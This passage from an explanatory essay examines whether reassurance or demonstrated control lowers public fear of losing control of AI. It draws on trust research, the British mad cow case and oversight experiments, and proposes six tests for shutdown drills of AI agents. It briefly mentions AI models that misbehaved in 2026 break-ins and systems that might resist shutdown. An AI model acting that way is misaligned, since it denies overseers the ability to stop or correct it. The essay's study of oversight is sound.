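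When the description mentioned one of the problems, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI. Distrust and the sense of lost control rose together here, so the two are related, though not the same.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this. One of the two trust questions was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and a text about faster services will almost automatically raise agreement with that. The paragraphs about problems more or less stated that control was being lost. The questions concerned democratic control, and none was about whether an AI system might act against everyone's wishes, including the government's.

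Party differences count against distrust of the government as the main source of the fear of AI. In May, Democrats were 33 points more likely than Republicans to doubt that government policy would keep AI use appropriate. If that distrust were the main source, Democrats should also be far more afraid of AI. In the September polls, however, the two parties differed much less over whether AI could destroy humanity, and hardly at all over keeping it under human control. These results don't rule out distrust of companies, which both parties share. In the CBS News poll, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought AI companies were after more power.

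Existing polls can't settle this question, partly because they combine separate issues in single questions. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence companies* (2026), YouGov asked Britons for one answer on whether companies can control their models and whether they can prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Someone who trusts a company to control its model, but not to prevent criminals from misusing it, can't express both views in one answer.

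A better survey would describe the same powerful AI system to everyone, with the same safeguards and test results, and randomly vary who runs it. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for policing with 4,200 people, varying whether a local sheriff or the FBI used the AI. But they studied trust and support, not fear of losing control. To measure that fear, a survey would need to ask separately how likely the people in charge are to misuse the system, and how likely the system is to act against their wishes without their being able to stop it.

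If people are less afraid of both misuse and losing control of AI when they trust the operator, distrust is part of the fear of losing control. If they are less afraid of misuse but just as afraid of losing control, the argument fails. But people may reasonably think a trusted operator is also more competent at stopping a runaway system, so the survey would have to vary the operator's honesty and technical skill separately.

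A change of government would provide an easier test. When the White House next changes hands, the parties will probably switch places on trust in federal AI policy, much as they did on confidence in AI itself between 2024 and 2026. If fear of losing control comes largely from distrust of the government, it should then fall among the winning party's supporters and rise among the losing party's. Pollsters would only need to start asking about this fear now and keep the wording the same.

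## Why does reassurance often fail, and when does it work?

About three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, which makes it hard for them to reassure the public that a risk is under control. But existing distrust can't be the whole reason reassurance fails, because governments have also lost the trust of people who at first believed them. Most of the research on how this happens is about nuclear power, food and vaccines.

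### Trust is easier to lose than to gain

For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic, the psychologist who studied dread, asked 103 college students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. For example, the students said that learning officials had falsified records would lower their trust far more than a year without problems would raise it.

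Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create, and he gave several reasons for it. People can see lies and accidents, but good management usually produces no event to notice. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible, and once they distrust someone, they tend to avoid or discount evidence in that person's favour. AI companies have the same difficulty, since a test in which a model stays within its limits doesn't make the news.

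The only good news that had a powerful effect in Slovic's study was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant, with legal authority to shut it down.

Some of the asymmetry may come from the choice of items, because falsifying records is a bigger event than having a quiet year. People's existing opinions matter too. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, and bad news again had more effect than good. But people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted news to suit those views. Since more Britons were against it, bad news had more effect overall. The asymmetry remained, though, among people with intermediate views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys, also found that both people's initial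 trust and the type of news mattered.

A reassuring statement about AI may therefore please those who already trust the company and do little for its opponents. It matters most to the undecided, who are also the most likely to be put off by the next piece of bad news.

### Judging the speaker instead of the hazard

Hardly anyone can inspect an AI model, so people may judge the company instead. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) tested whether people rely on trust when they know little about a hazard, using 91 participants and 25 hazards. Where people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it thought it much less risky. Where people knew a lot, trust and perceived risk were not significantly related, perhaps because they could judge the hazard themselves.

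The finding became influential, but a much larger study didn't replicate it. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the original study with 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and added eight hazards to the original 25. AI wasn't one of them. People who trusted the authorities did see less risk, but the link was modest and slightly stronger for hazards people felt they knew well (a coefficient of −0.18, where 0 means no link) than for those they felt they knew little about (−0.15).

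Pauer and colleagues then looked for another explanation and found that trust mattered only slightly more (−0.13 against −0.10) where people felt they had less personal control over a hazard than they wanted. This would be relevant to AI, since many people think they have no influence over it, but the researchers hadn't specified the analysis in advance.

It's also unclear whether trust reduces fear, because the influence could run the other way. Somebody who is frightened of pesticides may conclude that the regulators are doing a bad job. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a review of the field, acknowledges that most of the studies are surveys and reveal little about cause. It also concludes that trust matters more for some hazards and some groups than for others.

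Decades of research suggest that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest, according to *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005). Doctors do well on all three. The head of an AI company probably seems knowledgeable, but few Americans feel that the people leading AI development represent them, so expertise alone is unlikely to make a reassurance convincing.

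### Confident statements that turn out wrong

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. In it, 328 British adults imagined a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the figure was closer to 40%.

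Participants trusted the two speakers equally at first, although the researchers had expected the confident one to do better. Both lost trust after the bad news, but the confident speaker lost about a third of a standard deviation more. Admitting uncertainty gave the cautious speaker some protection, even though the 50% to 70% range had also been too optimistic compared with the actual 40%.

The two announcements differed in several ways, so the protection could have come from the range, the explanation or the more modest promise. The study also measured trust in the speaker who had been wrong. It's reasonable to infer that people would be less inclined to believe a later assurance, but the study didn't test that.

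Communicators often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range instead of a single number may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't change how people saw the source. Vague statements of uncertainty seem riskier. Batteux and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which trust and willingness to be vaccinated were lower when a speaker admitted to being unsure exactly how effective a vaccine would be.

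Outside medicine, the results are mixed. According to the same paper, people blamed intelligence forecasters less for failing to predict a terrorist attack if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty, but a study of geological forecasts found no such benefit. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites other research in which expressing uncertainty early made later bad news easier to accept.

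### Mad cow disease in Britain

The British government reassured the public about mad cow disease for years before it had to admit that people were probably dying of it. Government vets identified the disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in cattle in 1986. In February 1989 a committee of scientists under Sir Richard Southwood concluded that it was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. Ministers often repeated the conclusion but seldom mentioned the warning. They did take precautions, such as banning brains, spinal cords and some other cattle offal from human food in November 1989.

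In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, which raised the possibility that BSE could pass to other species. Some schools took beef off the menu. On 16 May John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his young daughter Cordelia a beefburger in front of reporters and photographers. The government's chief medical officer said around the same time that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef.

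The next day in the House of Commons, the Conservative MP Paul Marland accused the opposition of being guided by "a bogus professor and a dead cat", according to Hansard (1990), the official record. Gummer replied that people were bound to be anxious about such an unpleasant disease, but that anyone who tried "to make capital" out of their concern should examine their own motives.

Ministers kept reassuring the public for almost six more years. In December 1995 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" of people catching BSE from cattle. On 20 March 1996 he had to tell the Commons that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. Beef sales collapsed, and within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef.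 More than 170 people in Britain have died of this form of the disease.

A public inquiry into mad cow disease, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that British ministers had not deliberately lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* describes a policy of "sedation" meant to prevent panic and protect beef exports. The inquiry called the reassurance campaign a mistake. When the government reversed its position, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it told them about risk. The inquiry recommended openness, including about uncertainty, and thought the public could be trusted to respond rationally.

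Gummer defended feeding his daughter a hamburger. FWi's *Gummer on menu at BSE Inquiry* (1998) reports that he said in a written statement to the BSE Inquiry that he wouldn't have called beef safe unless he had eaten it himself or fed it to his children. The Independent's *Gummer unrepentant on feeding daughter a hamburger* reports that he spoke of a "personal benchmark" for important decisions.

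The burger was fairly good evidence that Gummer meant what he said, since few parents would knowingly risk a child's life for a photograph. But it didn't show that the meat was safe, because the human form of the disease takes years to develop. Cordelia would have looked equally well that afternoon whether or not the burger was infected. Even if she stayed healthy for decades, that would not show that other burgers were safe.

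Unannounced visits to slaughterhouses, with published results, would have tested whether the offal ban was working. When government vets made unannounced visits in 1995, they found serious failures, including pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. The reassurance may have contributed to these failures, because workers who kept hearing that beef was safe had little reason to take the ban seriously.

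The government's next major assurance to parents was correct, but many didn't believe it. From 1998, officials told them that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) did not cause autism. Uptake in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Some people took it as a bad sign when Tony Blair, then prime minister, refused to say whether his baby son had had the vaccine. Commentators often blamed BSE for the distrust, but newspapers were also giving the false claim about autism a great deal of space, so it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to BSE.

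### Being trustworthy and being trusted

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks governments have the wrong aim when they talk about rebuilding trust, as they often do after a scandal like this. In her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), and in later talks, she argues that trust is only worth having when people place it well. The investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much of it. An institution should therefore try to be trustworthy and give people the evidence to judge whether it is.

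For O'Neill, this means judging whether someone is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. Parents may trust a teacher to take a class but not to drive the school minibus. Gummer's burger was evidence of his honesty, but people needed to know whether the scientists understood the disease and whether the slaughterhouses were obeying the rules.

O'Neill also doubts that transparency is enough, because publishing a lot of information doesn't help people who can't assess it. Few members of the public could find the weak point in a long technical report on an AI model. She suggests that institutions instead make themselves vulnerable to the people they want to convince, as a shop does when it promises to take back unwanted goods.

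The Britons questioned by Poortinga and Pidgeon seemed to want something similar for genetically modified food. Their most important conditions for keeping trust included product labels, public consultation, company liability for any damage, and a test that could detect modified ingredients. Labels and a test let other people catch a dishonest company, and liability makes the company pay if it is wrong. The citizens' board in Slovic's study would have gone further, since it could have closed the plant.

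O'Neill's argument is hard to apply to public fear for two reasons. First, most people won't check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust whoever does, though that may still be an improvement if the checker has less to gain from a favourable result. Second, people can continue to distrust trustworthy institutions, as doctors who recommended the MMR vaccine discovered. The argument is about what people deserve from institutions, and giving them that may not make them less afraid.

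### AI companies that warn and reassure

Unlike the ministers who defended beef, AI companies also tell the public how dangerous their products could become. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. All three have also published plans for managing the risks of their most powerful models.

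AI companies can warn that AI is dangerous and also say they can manage the risk without contradicting themselves, just as a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation is dangerous and that they can perform it. But the patient can ask how many of the surgeon's earlier operations went well, and no company has a record of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Many scientists outside the companies give the same warning, while the claim that the companies can manage the risk depends mainly on their own evidence.

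When an AI company warns that its technology could destroy humanity, the warning could make its reassurance more believable, since people tend to trust speakers who admit something against their own interests. The warning could also look like advertising, because a technology that powerful may appeal to investors. Most Americans think AI companies are after more power, so many may see the warning as advertising.

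No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI company's reassurance, with or without a warning, makes people less afraid. The closest evidence is indirect. The warning text in Hou and colleagues' experiment lowered confidence in safety testing, so a company that warns of catastrophe may weaken its own claim that testing will prevent one. Wuttke and colleagues found in Britain that a favourable message can raise trust without making people feel more in control.

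Polls can only record how people expect to react. In a 2024 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 57% of Americans thought they would be less concerned about AI if businesses were transparent about how they used it. Their actual reaction may depend on what the businesses disclosed.

Anthropic's change of explanation for the 2026 break-ins shows how easily a company can overstate what it knows. If the results of Batteux and colleagues carry over to AI, the correction would have damaged trust less if the company had presented its first explanation as provisional. Still, Anthropic corrected itself within weeks and published its evidence, whereas British ministers took years. Nobody seems to have measured how the public responded.

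After the break-ins, the security firm Irregular gave an assurance that covered only "all known issues". The word "known" keeps the statement true even if someone later finds another fault, but people who remember it as saying that the firm had fixed everything would feel misled. Ministers similarly said there was no evidence that BSE could infect people. This was accurate for a time, but many people understandably took it to mean that beef was safe.

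### When calm statements help

Reassurance has worked in some cases. In the Czech Republic, about 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, but the public thought only about half did. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) studied about 2,100 people and told a randomly chosen group of them the true figure. Over the following nine months, vaccination was about four percentage points higher in that group than among the rest. The experiment measured vaccination, not fear, but it shows that a single accurate statement can have a lasting effect on behaviour.

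A calm official also seems to have helped after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner had played down the problem, other officials had contradicted one another, and reports spread that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. President Carter sent Harold Denton, an engineer from the nuclear regulator, who briefed reporters in plain language and became the main source of information. Denton's colleagues soon found that the bubble couldn't explode because there wasn't enough oxygen. Residents who had left began to return, but the reactor was also becoming more stable, so Denton's briefings were probably not the only reason.

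In both cases the statement was true, and nothing happened later to contradict it. It came from people with no obvious stake in downplaying the danger, and it answered a specific question that experts could settle.

An accurate test result doesn't always reassure people. Rolfe and Burton (2013) combined 14 trials of medical tests on patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill, and found that a normal result did little to reduce their worry. But patients may be easier to reassure if they know beforehand what a normal result would mean. In a study of 92 people having a heart test for chest pain, those who had this explained to them before the test felt more reassured after a normal result, and fewer of them still had chest pain a month later (Petrie et al., 2007).

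Reassurance about AI is most likely to work on narrow fears that turn out to be mistaken. Someone who thinks the models from the 2026 break-ins are still loose on the internet might be relieved to hear from an independent investigator that they aren't, as long as the investigator has been able to check. Experts disagree about the larger fear, that people will one day be unable to stop a far more capable system, so anyone who confidently tells the public not to worry about it is taking the same risk as the ministers who promised that beef was safe.

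## What happens when people are shown control or given it?

Besides telling the public not to worry, a company can promise that a person makes the final decision, let users change what a system produces, or let people watch it work. Researchers have studied all three approaches, but mostly with ordinary software such as forecasting tools, and they usually measured trust or willingness to use a system rather than fear of losing control.

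A promise of control is easily mistaken for control itself. A patient who reads "A doctor checks every result" has to take it on trust. If such statements reassure people about as well as real control does, the case for demonstrating control rather than just promising it is weaker than it looks.

### Being told that a person decides

Naomi Aoki tested the effect of telling people that humans would stay involved in decisions, using an online experiment in Japan about AI that draws up nursing-care plans. Participants trusted the AI more if they were told this. The paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, includes the words "the importance of the assurance", which is accurate because participants were told about human involvement but didn't see it.

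*Human oversight of AI*, a psychology essay from In-Mind, reports that other studies have had similar results. People may expect a human overseer to catch mistakes, explain the result, listen to objections or take the blame if something goes wrong. These expectations can be wrong. Patients may trust an AI system's diagnoses more because a doctor signed them, even if the doctor has no idea how the system reached them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, also reports that people tend to support AI that helps humans do a job more than AI that replaces their judgement.

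A study can exaggerate how much people care about oversight if it mentions no other feature. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of options that differ in several features. Because researchers set the features at random, they can estimate how much each one changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over the others.

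In December 2019, Horvath and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing permits. Each person compared five pairs of systems for work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. Councils gave out the parking permits either by address, which left officials little discretion, or according to need, which left them a lot. The table shows how much some features changed a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

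| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants can't appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

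Human involvement made a system slightly more popular for visas and perhaps for parking permits given out by address. For permits based on need, 75% human involvement made no clear difference. People preferred officials to make only a quarter of the decision, perhaps because they didn't trust council staff to judge whose need was greatest. Horvath and colleagues had expected human involvement to make up for other faults, such as poor accuracy or the lack of an appeal, but they found little sign of this.

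Accuracy mattered far more, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the improvement in accuracy was so large. An algorithm that is right 99% of the time makes a twentieth as many mistakes as one that is right 80% of the time. The experiment may also understate the appeal of having a person involved, because participants never saw a system without an official. Every description began by saying that an administrator processes the application, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision.

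The right to appeal was worth at least twice as much as human involvement in all three cases. An appeal gives the applicant some personal control after the decision, while an official who shares in the decision may never hear from the applicant. People may care more about being able to do something if the result is wrong than about having a human somewhere in the process.

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) found even less benefit from saying that a person decides. Its 320 participants, recruited online, rated two decisions, the length of a prison sentence and the contents of a meal plan. They rated the process about equally trustworthy whether a person made the final decision with an AI system's help (2.3 out of 4) or the AI decided alone (2.2). They liked the process slightly better with a person in charge, but thought the AI would be slightly more consistent.

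Participants' comments suggest that opposing opinions may have cancelled out. One participant worried that a judge would bring "personal biases" to sentencing, while another objected that an AI "lacks empathy and intuition". The effect of promising a human decision-maker may therefore depend on whether the audience thinks people or machines are fairer.

Two other statements did raise trust. The rating was 2.4 when participants read that information about the model's training and testing would be available, and 2.0 when they read that it wouldn't. It was also higher when they read that someone could examine the model and understand the reasons for its decisions (2.4 compared with 2.1). The first result is partly due to the questionnaire's wording, because one of the four items on trustworthiness asked whether the decision-maker needed more information about training and testing. But participants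 also rated their liking of the process about half a point higher when the information was available, and the questions about liking didn't have this flaw.

Participants in Ashoori and Weisz's study never saw any test results, but a sentence saying that the information would be available was enough to raise their trust. Together with Aoki's experiment, this counts against a sharp contrast between showing people control and telling them about it, since a statement alone about control or openness can raise trust.

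That trust may not last. In all these experiments, people answered soon after reading the text, and nothing later contradicted it. In the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, participants lost more trust in a speaker who turned out to be wrong if the speaker had been confident. A patient who learns that the doctor approves every AI diagnosis within seconds might react similarly.

### Being able to change the result

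The evidence is stronger when people get some control themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied whether people would rely on an imperfect algorithm. Participants used nine facts about each American high-school student to predict how well the student had done on a standardised maths test, and could earn more money by being more accurate.

Participants first learned that a statistical model could make the forecasts for them, but that it was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Some then chose between using the model's forecasts exactly as they were and relying entirely on their own. Others had the same choice but could adjust the model's forecasts within limits. Nine years later, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the idea with a different task, in which people predicted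 how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose a model they couldn't change | Chose a model they could adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | 288 | 32% | 76% (every forecast, by up to 10 points); 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 points); 71% (5 points); 68% (2 points) |
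| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |

Being able to adjust the model made people much more willing to use it, and how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. Two percentile points is a small adjustment to a model that is off by 17.5 on average, and participants who could change a forecast by two points changed it by only 1.3 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want *some* control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control.

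This control seems to make people more comfortable with the model later too. In a third experiment with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned participants a method for their first ten forecasts and let them choose one for the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with their method. They were also more willing to give up control. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had started without control. Another possible explanation is that people who couldn't adjust the model hadn't made any forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how hard forecasting was.

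People want a say in forecasts made by other people as well as by algorithms. In another experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an ordinary person who had done the task before. Letting participants make small adjustments raised the share who accepted the forecasts from 46% to 69% for the algorithm and from 21% to 41% for the person. People apparently dislike committing in advance to any adviser that is bound to make mistakes.

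People can also want control over an AI system they trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people rated their trust in an AI system and chose how far to rely on it. They delegated the task completely in 12% of trials. Even when their trust was high, they checked the AI's work or rejected its help about four times out of five. This fits the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, in which people could think better of their government for using AI and still feel less in control.

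One set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review a system that seemed to detect faces in photographs. It was right 80% of the time throughout. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse.

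Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better after spending time fixing them. An earlier version of the study found that correcting the system also lowered trust in it. The new paper's abstract repeats this finding, but the difference in trust wasn't statistically significant in the enlarged experiment. Whether participants believed the system was learning from their corrections also made no difference.

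The effect disappeared when the task was partly a matter of opinion. In two more experiments, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and some participants could change the list of words it treated as most important. These participants didn't think worse of the program than the others did. People may enjoy control more when it lets them bring a system closer to their own views than when it means correcting obvious errors.

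Human oversight of AI often involves the second kind of work. A person who reviews an AI system's decisions all day may come to think less of the system than a member of the public who only hears that someone is reviewing them. That isn't necessarily bad if the system is wrong a fifth of the time.

None of these experiments measured fear of losing control of AI. They gave people personal control over a forecast or a classification, which has little to do with whether anyone could stop a system that acts against human wishes. People who use chatbots every day already have this kind of personal control, since they can edit or ignore the output. Yet in the Rutgers survey, daily users were about as worried about AI as everyone else.

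### Watching the system work

Seeing how a system performs can make people less willing to rely on it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014), most participants who knew nothing about an algorithm's performance chose it over their own judgement. Those who had watched it make forecasts were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better than the human.

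People seem to forgive a human for mistakes that would make them avoid an algorithm. This is a problem for an AI company that publishes honest test results. For example, people who read about Anthropic's simulated rerun of one of the 2026 break-ins may notice only that even the newer models often misbehaved.

The participants, though, were watching how well an algorithm performed, not whether anyone could control it. A system that makes a dangerous mistake and then shuts down on command has performed badly but remained under control. Seeing this could make people less afraid that nobody can stop the system, but also less willing to use it. An experiment that measures only trust could fail to separate these two effects.

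Explaining how an algorithm works may have little effect on whether people choose it. Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their participants charts of how the model used information such as the temperature and the time of day. The model was chosen by 64% of those who saw the charts and 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected a larger effect and suggest that people may not have studied the charts closely. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. But the same participants responded clearly to being able to change the forecasts, so a little control had more effect than an explanation in this experiment.

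Driverless cars show people AI at work more vividly. Field studies often find that passengers trust such cars more after a ride. In one of the larger studies, from 2018, Zhigang Xu and colleagues gave 300 students in China a ride in an automated car, and the students trusted it more afterwards.

The passengers had a different experience from the people who watched an algorithm make forecasts, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. People can see when a forecast misses, but a passenger is unlikely to notice any errors during a smooth ride. If the car had braked hard for no reason, the passengers might well have lost trust instead.

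Like the minister's burger, a smooth ride is also weak evidence of safety. Serious accidents are rare even with bad drivers, so most rides would go smoothly whether the risk was small or fairly large. People who agree to ride in a driverless car may be more open to the technology than those who refuse. In many trials, a member of staff is on board to take over if necessary, so passengers may partly be trusting that person.

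Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the nuclear power stations in England and Wales, moved spent fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks. On 17 July 1984, it crashed a train with nobody on board into a flask at about 100 miles an hour to show that the flask could survive an accident. Journalists and television crews watched the crash, on a test track in Leicestershire. It wrecked the locomotive, but the flask, which contained no radioactive fuel, stayed sealed and lost almost none of its internal pressure.

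The board took a risk by running the test in front of an audience, because a split flask would have been a disaster for its reputation. But its engineers had already carried out other tests and were confident of the result. The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that the crash was a display of what the engineers already knew, not an experiment. Greenpeace objected that other accidents, such as a crash into something more solid than a locomotive, might have damaged a flask more. Most viewers had no way to judge how hard a test the board had chosen.

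It's unclear whether the crash made people less worried about nuclear trains. The press coverage shows that they had a chance to see it, but measuring its effect would require polls taken before and after. Any effect would soon have become hard to trace, because the Chernobyl disaster followed less than two years later.

### What people say would make them more comfortable

Surveys offer a different kind of evidence, because respondents may never have seen the safeguards they favour in use. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that came with assurances such as human oversight, reliability monitoring and independent checks.

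The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 3,500 people in the UK what would make them more comfortable with AI. In results published in 2025, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% about two years earlier. The next most common choices were procedures for appealing against an AI system's decision (65%) and information about how AI had been used to reach a decision (61%). Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 55% of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

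These answers concern democratic and personal control more than the danger that a system escapes everyone's control. On a British survey question that came closer to that danger, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. A regulator with that power can withdraw a faulty product from the market, but may not be able to stop a system that resists being switched off.

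People can be wrong about what would reassure them. Someone who ticks "laws and regulation" doesn't have to picture a particular law, pay for it or find out whether anyone enforces it. Human oversight, for example, is very popular when pollsters ask about it by itself, but it had only a small influence on people's choices in the conjoint experiment, where they had to weigh it against accuracy and cost.

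The same caution applies to information about how AI reaches a decision. Most people in the British survey thought it would make them more comfortable, yet in Bohlen and colleagues' experiment an explanation of the model barely affected whether people used it. Both results could be right, because comfort is different from use and bicycle forecasts matter much less than a decision about someone's benefits. But when a survey conflicts with an experiment on behaviour, the experiment is usually the better guide to what people will do.

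### How far this supports showing over telling

None of these studies compares a demonstration of control with a reassurance and then measures how afraid people are of losing control of AI. Their results also can't be ranked on a single scale, because they measure different things. When people choosing whether to use a forecasting model could adjust its forecasts, the share who chose it rose by 21 to 44 percentage points. The promise of a human decision-maker changed a trust rating by a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, but that rating measured opinions about a prison sentence or a meal plan.

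The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that control matters more than reassurance. In several experiments in which people's own money was at stake, they were much more willing to rely on an imperfect system if they could change what it did, even slightly. No comparable evidence shows that watching somebody else control a system has the same effect. It may, but the experiments on adjustable forecasts didn't test this.

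This is a serious gap, because personal control can't prevent the loss of control that some people fear. A bank can let every customer challenge a decision, but nobody can give every citizen an off switch for the most powerful AI models. Most people will have to rely on an engineer or a regulator to stop such a system, and can only judge from the outside whether that person can. Research on public attitudes has rarely covered such systems so far. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, was almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed.

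## What counts as showing that humans control AI, and when does it mislead?

Nobody can tell by looking at a powerful AI model whether its makers could stop it, so the public has to judge from what companies and governments show it. In 2026, that included outside evaluators working in AI companies' offices and California ordering driverless cars off its freeways. Some of this is good evidence of human control, some is little better than a promise, and even a serious demonstration can give a false impression.

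### Six tests

Suppose an AI company wants to show that its staff can shut down its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The demonstration is worth more if it meets six conditions:

1. The company stated its claim beforehand, for example that staff would stop every agent within ten minutes. If it sets the target afterwards, almost any result can look like a success.
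2. The result could have gone against the company. Switching off one idle agent proves very little, because nobody expected that to fail.
3. Someone with no stake in the result watched and could check the records.
4. Conditions resembled real use. Agents in the middle of ordinary work on thousands of computers are harder to stop than a single copy in a laboratory.
5. The company published its failures. A film of a perfect shutdown is less impressive if it shows the fifth attempt.
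6. Someone had the power to stop the system, preferably including someone outside the company, which may have reasons to keep it running.

Passing a drill is stronger evidence of control when companies without control are likely to fail it. In an invented example, a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a company can control its agents. If companies with control pass the drill 95% of the time and companies without it pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise that estimate only to 51%. If companies without control pass just 30% of the time, a pass should raise it to 76%.

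By these standards, the train crash with the nuclear flask was a better demonstration than Gummer's burger, because the flask could have split in front of the journalists. But the standards only help to judge how much a demonstration *should* convince people, and nobody seems to have studied whether people are less afraid after a demonstration that meets more of them.

### Five cases from 2026

The table applies the tests to five cases. OpenAI's assessors and the White House's auditors had barely started work by early December, so those entries describe what the companies have agreed to.

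| Test | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors agreed with the White House | California's order to Waymo | US and Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim stated beforehand | Yes, in Anthropic's August risk report | Yes, in the scope of each assessment | Not yet | No, nobody planned a test | Yes, but too vague to check |
| Could have gone against it | Yes, and partly did | Yes | Depends on the standards | Yes, the cars failed | No |
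| Watcher without a stake | Mostly; unpaid, but with social ties | Mostly; on terms agreed with OpenAI | Doubtful; companies hire their own | Yes, police and the state | No |
| Like real use | Yes, internal company data | Yes, real training and internal use | Unknown | Yes, public freeways | No |
| Failures published | Conclusions yes, most key evidence no | Promised, with possible redactions | Unknown | Yes, in outline | No |
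| Power to stop the system | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI | Only the companies | Yes, and the state used it | Unclear |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the information relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the information and publish their conclusions.

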